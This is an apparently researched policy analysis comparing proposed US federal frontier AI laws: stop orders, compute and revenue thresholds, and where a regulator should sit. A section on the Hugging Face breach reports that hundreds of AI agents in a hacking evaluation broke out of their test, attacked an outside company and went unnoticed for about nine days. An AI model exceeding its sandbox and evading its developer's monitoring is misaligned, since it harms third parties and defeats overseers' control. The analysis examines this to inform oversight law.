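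The damage threshold doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose experts think Calder's model has a 2% chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack this month. The expected loss is $2 billion, but most likely nothing will happen. One judge might call that a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, while another might find a 2% chance too speculative and rule against the Commerce Department, even if nobody disputed its evidence.

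The court would also have to consider how a stop order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. But the department would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe, and few judges would let lost sales outweigh that. Calder's lawyers could make a better argument if hospitals relied on the model. The omission would be a serious flaw if the judge weighed the harm from an order before deciding whether the model was dangerous.

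Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, partly defended the draft in reactions collected by the newsletter thezvi. He considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways, but thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers if Congress doesn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic's experience in June supports that concern. The Commerce Department forced its models offline with a letter that gave no specifics, whereas a judge would have asked for evidence.

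But a careless developer facing a competent Commerce Department would have the same protection. Congress could reduce the risk on both sides by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately, but only for a week or two unless a judge agreed to extend the order. The July FRONTIER text comes closer to this, since its emergency orders expire and the Secretary must justify them at a hearing.

Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model. It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented the Commerce Department from using its June letter. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a petition to a judge as the only way to halt a model. But the department could reply that the letter restricted exports and that Anthropic itself chose to shut the models down for everyone.

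Anthropic may no longer want everything in the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part that overrides state law. Amodei then called for independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models in his outline of 30 November, according to Common Dreams. That account doesn't mention a judge, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has dropped that requirement.

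### Would any of them have reached the Hugging Face breach?

The breach began in an internal evaluation in which OpenAI prompted its models to try advanced attacks, to measure how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They used a GPT model and another that OpenAI had not released. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, after early coverage had described only one.

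Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, moved to contain them, and told the public the next day. For a week after the attack ended, no official could have known which company to send an order to. The table assumes that each proposal was already fully in force.

| Proposal | Does the wording reach the breach? | Who could act | How fast | On what proof |
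|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Liability probably does; the testing duty might not | The Commerce Secretary; Hugging Face in court | An order once officials knew; a lawsuit could take years | Serious and immediate danger for an order; an unintended action against a third party for liability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | DHS | A company report within 15 days, then consultation | A covered incident and an emergency such as loss of control |
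| Senate plan | The duty of care might; the power to block releases does not | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a court challenge | Not settled | Failure to take reasonable steps |
| Anthropic's draft | The type of risk fits; the scale probably does not | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Once the department had won a court order | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

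The **AI Kill Switch Act** is a poor fit for this breach, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach started inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, and that the GPT model was already on sale. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to complete the evaluation.

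Even if DHS won that argument, the bill might not have changed much. OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack, well inside the 15-day deadline, and it could contain the agents once it knew about them. But for the previous nine days it hadn't noticed what its agents were doing, so it would have had no reason to use a kill switch. Lieu and Moran could fix the coverage problem by including any test that affects computers outside the company, but they would also have to require monitoring to address the slow detection.

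The **Senate plan** would let officials block a release, but that would not have helped here because the agents were using the new model inside OpenAI. The duty of care is more promising, because the Commerce Secretary could have asked why a model with instructions to hack had any access to the internet and whether anyone was monitoring it. But if the final bill covered only biological and nuclear threats, as Cruz described, it would not apply to a cyberattack.

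Under **Anthropic's draft**, the breach would match two of the listed dangers, since it was a cyberattack and the agents behind it had escaped their developer's control. The Commerce Department could also ask a judge to stop internal use, so it wouldn't matter that one of the models was unreleased. The difficulty would be showing enough harm. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading labs had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

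The Commerce Department wouldn't have to wait for that much damage, because the draft covers future harm. The department could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might attack a hospital network or a power grid next. But by the time officials knew whom to sue, OpenAI had started containing the agents, and its lawyers would have said that harm was no longer imminent. The draft's separate provisions on containment failures, which Hashim considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, might be more useful because they deal with escapes directly.

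The **SAFE AI Act** has the best chance of preventing a similar breach, but that depends on what counts as internal deployment. If the term means letting employees use a model for their work, a hacking evaluation comes before deployment, and the law might not require government testers to review it. If government testers had also had access to the company's own tests, they could have checked the sealed environment before OpenAI started. They would have to be just as careful with their own tests, since measuring a model's hacking ability requires letting it try to hack something.

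The president would also have had to sign the bill by 11 January 2025 for the duties with an 18-month wait to be in force on 11 July 2026. The emergency power would have been available sooner, but the Secretary, like the Commerce Department under Anthropic's draft, would have faced an attack that was over before anyone knew who was behind it.

A developer can be liable even if nobody detects its agents during an attack. As a third party, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for the cost of the breach after 21 July. OpenAI might have argued that the attack wasn't "unintended", because it had told its models to hack. But it had not told them to hack Hugging Face, and a court would probably see the attack as the kind of accident the bill is meant to cover.

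## Which developers and models would be covered?

Under the July FRONTIER text, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains or begins to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The House bill text then sorts these developers by revenue and spending, and only the bigger ones would face audits. Other proposals base coverage on the cost of the computing, what a model can do, or an official's judgment.

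A bill's coverage depends on how it combines its tests as well as on the thresholds it sets. Two tests joined by "and" cover fewer companies than the same tests joined by "or", and news reports sometimes confuse them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI company only if it has over $500 million in annual revenue, has a model that uses $100 million worth of computing power, and offers the system to others. FindLaw wrote that the bill would apply if either the revenue test or the computing test was met. FindLaw's version would cover a company with $600 million in revenue whose model falls below the computing threshold, but the bill would not.

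According to Baker Botts, the policy framework Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Proposal | Model test | Company test | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | None | One test |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue; at least $1 billion in AI development spending (both over 36 months) | And |
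| FRONTIER Act (July), very large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue; at least $10 billion in AI development spending (both over 36 months) | And |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | A frontier model | Over $50 million in revenue; over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | And |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing | Offers the system to others; earned at least $500 million from it the year before | And |
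| Anthropic's June framework | A very large model | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue; over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | The model test and either company test |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | None | One test |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Matches or exceeds human cognition, or could dominate humans | None | Or |
| National AI Charter Act | None for the company charter | Any AI company; a $1 billion valuation decides who grants the charter | One test |
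| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Cyber capabilities, as judged by the NSA director | None | Official designation |
| SAFE AI Act (November announcement) | "Frontier models" | "Frontier labs" | No figures given |
| MONITOR Act (December announcement) | The "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development | Not stated | Not stated |

The wording for the last two comes from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs and from Schiff's release, as carried by Targeted News Service. The American AI Security Act would make the executive order's review mandatory, so it would presumably depend on a similar judgment about capabilities.

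The FRONTIER Act's revenue test for large developers is easier to meet than it looks, because $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year. The spending test excludes more companies, at $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year. Companies in each tier would also have to meet the requirements for the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

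All these FRONTIER figures could change. Trahan's office published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's text was still unpublished.

### Estimating training compute

A compute threshold, such as 10^26, is a coverage test based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

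Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the company stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the Act would not apply, although the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Calder's model had 5 trillion parameters in total but used 1 trillion for each token, the estimate would stay the same. An official who entered the total instead would get a figure five times too high.

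The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to good answers. Suppose Calder trains the same model on only 11 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and Calder trains it on all of them, which takes another 3 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25. Generating the attempts also takes about 10^25 operations, at two per parameter for each token. If those operations count, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the law applies.

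The July text counts the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning. The natural reading includes the computing used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, since that training can't happen without them, but the bill doesn't state this explicitly.

The training total does not include computing at run time, when people use the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if allowed to reason for longer. With 1 trillion active parameters, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, a tiny fraction of the training total. Calder could therefore train a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, let it reason at great length, and stay outside the law even if the model outperformed a covered one. Adding run-time computing to the total would not work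 well, because the amount depends on how much customers use the model, so Calder would not know before release whether the law applied. A better approach would be to test what the model can do at the setting that uses the most computing.

Officials also need a way to check a developer's figures. The bill that Senator Romney's group introduced in Congress in December 2024 defined a "covered data center" as one able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a site would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Knowing where these sites are would help officials spot a large training run that a developer had not reported.

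### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without coming near the threshold.

Tripling is close to the best-known estimate, but the uncertainty is large. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

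| Computing needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

These figures measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help build a weapon. The data also end before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement appears only at large scale and that small models have progressed far more slowly. A developer working well below the threshold may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

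Even at the slowest rate in the table, a regulator would have reason to lower the threshold within two years. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The same clause requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

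A law might still allow increases in the threshold because, as chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some that are years behind the leaders. A fixed threshold can thus both miss dangerous models and burden ordinary companies. No single number solves both problems, although the FRONTIER Act reduces the burden on ordinary companies by reserving its audits for companies that spend heavily.

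In October, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reported by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If he is right about the number, the draft would already cover the models that a 10^26 threshold might miss two years from now. His prediction is less plausible if the draft keeps the revenue and research spending tests from Anthropic's June framework, because few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research.

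Unlike a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing would depend on the price of computing. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the two thresholds start out fairly close. If the price halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million and fall below the Act's threshold. Because the bill uses the "prevailing" cloud price, a model already on the market might drop out of coverage without being changed. But DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could make them stricter or looser.

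### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a way to avoid most of this counting in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Congress would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of particular models. A company might be covered if it spent a certain amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development each year.

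Part of their argument is that compute thresholds are weak, since reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning make training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. They also argued that many of the risks come from how a company operates. A thief who steals model weights exploits the company's security, and a company can misuse a model it never releases. Rules for the whole company could cover both risks without anyone having to decide when one model ends and the next begins. A high spending threshold would also exempt small developers.

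Spending is easier to check than danger because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software that has nothing to do with biological weapons, while a small laboratory could build a specialized biology model for a few million dollars. A company could also stay under a spending threshold by dividing its work among several firms, so the law would need to add their budgets together.

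The July FRONTIER text counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. The Kill Switch Act's definition covers any company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same owner. FRONTIER was probably meant to cover the same companies, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix the problem.

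Whether a rule should cover companies or models also depends on the duty it imposes. An auditor can examine a company's security and decision-making without focusing on one model, so a company test suits an audit. A license required before release has to apply to a particular model, as does an order to stop one. Congress could use both kinds of test, as the FRONTIER Act does, but the company test can then exempt a dangerous model if its developer has little revenue.

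### A rich lab with no revenue

Under the June draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a "frontier developer", whereas state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would therefore have excluded a company that had no customers but spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI research every year. The heaviest duties began at $500 million in revenue, a threshold that would have covered Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

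The July text fixes only part of this. Calder would be a frontier developer and could receive a stop order, but it would face neither audit because it would not meet the revenue test.

Calder might still count as a large developer, because the bill does not define "gross revenues". If Calder kept $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $80 million a year, and counting that interest as revenue would make it a large developer. Congress could avoid this question by covering developers that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, as Anthropic's framework does, instead of only those that meet both. Calder would then qualify on its spending alone. The Kill Switch Act would not apply to Calder, because Calder sells nothing.

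### A small firm that fine-tunes a large model

The July FRONTIER text adds the operations used to train a model to those used in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A ten-person firm could download a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with another 10^22, for about $14,000 at the chip price assumed above. If "the developer" includes this firm, the fine-tuning makes it a frontier developer. If the phrase means only the company that built the original model, nobody may be responsible for the changed model, even if the fine-tuning removed its safeguards.

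The broad reading would impose federal duties on thousands of firms that make harmless changes, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary, while the narrow reading would miss the few firms that make a model more dangerous. A rule based on the type of change would work better. For example, it could cover only firms that remove safeguards or train the model on weapons data.

The bill puts some responsibility on the original developer. Enabling a new fine-tuning capability can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new disclosure, so the original company would have to consider what customers might do with it. The 2025 testing bill is worded more broadly. It says that "no person" may deploy an advanced system without complying, according to the copy at Congress.wiki, but the duties themselves fall on developers.

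### A model used only inside the company

The FRONTIER Act could cover an internal model because a company becomes a frontier developer when training starts, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, storage and use. The bill requires that a model be "used in interstate or foreign commerce", and Calder might argue that a model its engineers use in one building does not meet this requirement. That argument would probably fail if the engineers used the model to build products for customers around the country.

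The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to others, so it excludes internal models. Its revenue test could also exempt a new model after release, because the company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If Calder released its model in January 2028, the model would have earned nothing in 2027, so the law might not cover it until January 2029, however successful it was. DHS could avoid this by treating successive models as a single technology. Otherwise, the newest and probably most capable models would be exempt while older ones were covered.

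### Foreign and open-weight models

A foreign developer that sells access to Americans would fall under the FRONTIER Act, which applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce". Collecting a fine would be difficult if the company had no offices or money in the United States. Officials could threaten to block its access to American customers, but this would have little effect on a company that earned nothing from them.

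The problem is harder if the developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The July text lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so an American company such as Calder could not rely on the disclosure it made when it first offered the model as a paid service. After the release, neither a stop order nor a revoked license would be of use against copies that people had already downloaded. The power to issue stop orders applies to frontier developers, so it might not cover a company that hosts models but has trained none.

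The Kill Switch Act would rarely cover the developer of an open-weight model. It applies to systems offered through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which may not include downloads. A free model is also unlikely to bring in the required $500 million. The Act exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use, even if the system is dangerous.

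The bill could still cover an American cloud company that runs a foreign open-weight model for customers, because it applies to operators as well as developers. If the company earned enough from the service, DHS could order it to shut down the service. Customers would then lose access through that company, but an attacker who had downloaded the weights and had enough chips could still run the model.

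## Should the regulator sit inside NIST?

The three leading bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which leaves open whether it should sit in NIST, a Commerce agency. CAISI is already in NIST, and leading developers voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Congress could give CAISI that power within NIST, move CAISI elsewhere, or create a separate enforcement body.

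### How CAISI began

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in NIST. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested models from both companies.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, FedScoop reported. He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but Lutnick also wanted it to support American innovation and examine foreign systems. That September, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

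Lutnick could change the institute's name and priorities himself because it had no founding statute. The Great American AI Act would have given it one, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted. Without a statute, a future Secretary could close CAISI, and developers could presumably stop sharing their models.

CAISI also has little money. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress took up that month allowed CAISI up to $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which the think tank considers too small to assess models systematically. The higher figure may include money from other sources. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overhead, $10 million pays for about 33 people and leaves nothing for computing.

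Keeping those people is another problem. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described CAISI as sidelined and short of talent after the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had joined in 2024. The post called CAISI unlikely to function particularly well in the near future. This is one observer's judgment, but losing even two senior people would weaken a body with a few dozen specialists.

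### Three versions in two months

In the summer of 2026, House members proposed three arrangements. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have directed the Commerce Secretary to establish CAISI by statute, without placing it in NIST. CAISI would also have licensed the IVOs, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office.

The U.S. House of Representatives' narrower *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after that draft. It would put a renamed center in NIST and explicitly deny its director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The July FRONTIER text left CAISI out and gave the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

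| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | CAISI | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Location | Commerce Department, not placed in NIST | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Licenses auditors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
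| Special hiring power | Yes | Up to 15 technical experts | None |

Even the $100 million would have been only an authorization, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year and could have chosen a smaller amount.

The center's special hiring power could matter as much as its budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center pay each of its 15 experts up to the vice president's salary and skip the normal federal hiring rules. AI companies could still pay far more, but the center could quickly make an offer to someone willing to take a pay cut.

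The LessWrong post pointed out that the July FRONTIER text creates its Under Secretary in a single line of definitions. The office would have very limited power to charge fees and only 180 days to write its main rules. If the Secretary took two months to choose someone, and that person took three more to hire a staff, they would have about a month left to write the rules for licensing auditors.

The Secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. That would save time, but the appointee would not face a public hearing on how they planned to use major powers to regulate AI. NIST's director is also an under secretary, so the new official would presumably work alongside NIST rather than report to it.

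It is less clear whether the newer bills would put the regulator inside NIST. Hashim and colleagues don't specify how the regulator in MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act would relate to NIST. The SAFE AI Act would give powers directly to CAISI, which could require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. If the bill left CAISI in NIST, an agency that writes voluntary standards would be deciding how quickly companies could improve their models.

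### Staying in NIST or leaving

The best reason to keep CAISI in NIST is that testing AI is still largely a problem of measurement. NIST has scientists who work on this, and the January spending package set aside at least $55 million for its AI measurement research, more than five times the maximum for CAISI. A tester unsure whether a benchmark is reliable can ask colleagues in the same institute. CAISI would probably lose some of that everyday contact if it moved, although the June draft of the Great American AI Act would still have had it collaborate with NIST's laboratories.

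Trust is another reason to keep the regulator out of NIST. A company may be more willing to tell a scientist about a worrying test result than to tell someone who can fine it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would reinforce that trust by keeping the information developers share confidential and barring any government from using it to regulate the related activity. The center would also have to consult AI developers before publishing standards, which could improve the standards but would give the companies an early chance to weaken them.

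Developers already have reason to doubt that housing testing in NIST keeps it separate from enforcement. Anthropic says it had cooperated with government testers before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June. The Commerce Secretary oversees both NIST and export controls, so CAISI's position inside NIST did not protect the company.

Trust also matters less once testing is mandatory, because a company can't withdraw its model in protest. But it can still answer questions slowly and volunteer no information, so testers would have to search for weaknesses that the company's engineers could have shown them quickly.

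In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) supported moving CAISI out of NIST and making it a regulatory agency. He argued that serious AI regulation may become necessary within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government could provide it. An agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wanted Congress to start building one immediately. He preferred this to relying on states, which have much less experience with complex national regulation.

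His argument supports building a regulator now more than it supports any particular location. Congress could also expand CAISI inside NIST. But a regulator there would have to go through NIST's director to reach the Commerce Secretary, which could slow an emergency order. It would also compete for money with the institute's other programs. The AI Security and Innovation Act would partly address the reporting problem by letting the center's director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

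Even that bill leaves the location open. It would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study whether the center should move elsewhere in Commerce or become its own agency. Third Way would accept having either CAISI or IVOs vet models, as long as CAISI had enough money.

### Testing in NIST, enforcement elsewhere

Congress can assign testing and enforcement to different agencies, and it divided similar work for voting machines in the Help America Vote Act of 2002. NIST evaluates private testing laboratories and recommends qualified ones to a separate body, the Election Assistance Commission, which accredits the laboratories and certifies the machines. States can choose whether to require that certification, so NIST's role doesn't make it an enforcement agency.

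For AI, NIST could develop tests and judge whether an IVO's methods were sound, while an enforcement bureau licensed the IVOs, imposed fines and issued stop orders. Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would fit on the NIST side. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI could measure this without any power to stop the work.

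The difficulty is deciding what the testers may tell the enforcers. Suppose a developer gives CAISI its model, and CAISI finds that the model helps trained biologists plan an attack. The developer would argue that the AI Security and Innovation Act bars officials from using this finding to regulate it, because it had supplied the model. The government would answer that CAISI produced the finding itself. If the developer won, the enforcement bureau would need other evidence of a danger that CAISI had already found.

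Congress could let testers keep ordinary results confidential but require them to report an imminent danger. The July FRONTIER text already gives IVOs 72 hours to report one. Some developers would share less with testers as a result, but their candor does little to prevent a catastrophe if testers can't pass on evidence that one is imminent.

Dividing the work this way looks better than turning NIST into the regulator. The split would preserve NIST's scientific work and let Congress hire lawyers and inspectors for the enforcement bureau. It would still need a clear rule about who acts on a test result, or each body could wait for the other.

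### Other possible hosts

The enforcement bureau doesn't have to be in Commerce either. The table compares the main options, including a regulator in NIST.

| Host | Expertise | Security clearances | Independence | Enforcement experience | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI testing and measurement | Would need more for weapons work | Answers to the Commerce Secretary | Very little | Fast for testing, slower for enforcement |
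| Separate Commerce bureau | Could draw on CAISI | Could draw on export-control staff | Answers to the Commerce Secretary | Export controls, in another bureau | Fairly fast if funded |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, computing and some biology | Strong | Answers to the Energy Secretary | Nuclear safety at its own contractors | Fairly fast for testing |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyberattacks and codes | Strong | Answers to the Defense Secretary | Little with private developers | Fast for cyber tests |
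| Homeland Security | Cyber defense and infrastructure | Good | Answers to the Homeland Security Secretary | Chemical plants until 2023 | Moderate |
| Independent commission | Would have to hire it | Would have to obtain them | Depends on whether the president can dismiss members | None at first | Slow |
| New department | Would have to hire or transfer it | Would have to obtain them | Answers to the president | None at first | Probably the slowest |
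| Supervised private body | Could pay more than the government | Would need federal approval | Risks depending on industry | Depends on powers Congress allows | Moderate |

A **separate Commerce bureau** would be the easiest way to combine CAISI's knowledge with enforcement, but Commerce also promotes American business, and its recent export-control work raises doubts about whether it can stand up to large companies. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Neither matter proves that a company captured the department,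 but an AI regulator there would need strong conflict-of-interest rules.

The Energy Department could draw on national laboratories that work with nuclear secrets and run some of the world's fastest computers, which helps explain why Hawley and Blumenthal chose it for their 2025 testing bill. But it also uses and promotes AI for research, so it could face a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished that commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

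The NSA would be strongest on cyberattacks but would need outside help with biological and chemical weapons. It also gathers intelligence by exploiting software flaws, so it might see a model that finds such flaws as useful, when a safety regulator should be worried about it. Because much of its work is secret, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the agency had put safety or intelligence gathering first.

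The Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is much larger than CAISI. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal 2027, including more than $60 million to hire for critical positions, MeriTalk reported. At least $5 million of the proposal would go to AI-enabled security tests that help civilian agencies defend themselves, which is different from judging whether a new model is safe to release. CISA has experience enforcing security rules at chemical plants, but it lost that authority in 2023 when Congress let the law expire.

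A **new department** could avoid inheriting another agency's priorities, but it would take time to build, and an AI emergency could happen before it was ready. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, mostly by absorbing 22 existing agencies. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would have far fewer to absorb.

In July, administration officials were considering, among other options, a private watchdog under federal supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues. FINRA is a private organization that oversees stockbrokers, charges its members fees and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can review its penalties. An AI version could pay enough to recruit engineers from the leading companies.

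With a single private regulator, developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, as they could among competing IVOs. But if six large companies paid most of the regulator's costs, they might gain influence over it and use that influence to disadvantage smaller competitors. A federal official would need the power to overrule it and expert staff to judge when to do so.

### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

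Congress has traditionally made a regulator independent by creating a commission whose members serve fixed terms and by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Trump challenged that limit in March 2025 by dismissing the FTC's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. Most justices seemed sympathetic to him at oral argument in December 2025.

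Under the 1935 rule, a member of an AI commission could refuse to approve a model the president wanted released and keep the job, but under the president's view of the Constitution, he could dismiss that member immediately. He could also remove every member from the other party and leave their seats empty, even if the law prevented him from filling them with members of his own party.

Even if the president could dismiss its members, a commission could still vote in public, publish dissents and explain its decisions, which would make political interference easier to see. But Trump issued an order in February 2025 requiring independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review. An AI commission under such an order would be less independent even if the president dismissed no one.

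The case matters less for the leading bills because they use the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss. The July FRONTIER text doesn't protect its Under Secretary from dismissal. Bullock raised a more immediate concern about the department, noting that Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety. Bullock still thought a law might be worth passing because later officials could use its powers.

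Congress could also protect the regulator's decisions instead of its officials. A law could set deadlines, require published reasons, and let a court review both a refusal to act and an order to stop a model. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval, but that wouldn't help if the president told Commerce not to bring a case. Letting states or injured people sue would cover some of those situations, though usually after the harm had occurred.

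### Why committees care about the address

The choice of agency also decides which members of Congress write the bill and oversee the regulator. In the House, the Science Committee handles NIST, so a testing center there would fit its jurisdiction. An enforcement bureau would fit the jurisdiction of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and much business regulation.

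This probably helps explain why the summer's proposals diverged after Obernolte and Trahan split up the Great American AI Act. The House referred the FRONTIER Act mainly to Energy and Commerce, but also to the Science Committee for the parts under that committee's jurisdiction, according to LegiScan. Placing the regulator in a different agency brings in different committees. The American AI Security Act, with its NSA reviews, went to Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence Committee, while the AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security.

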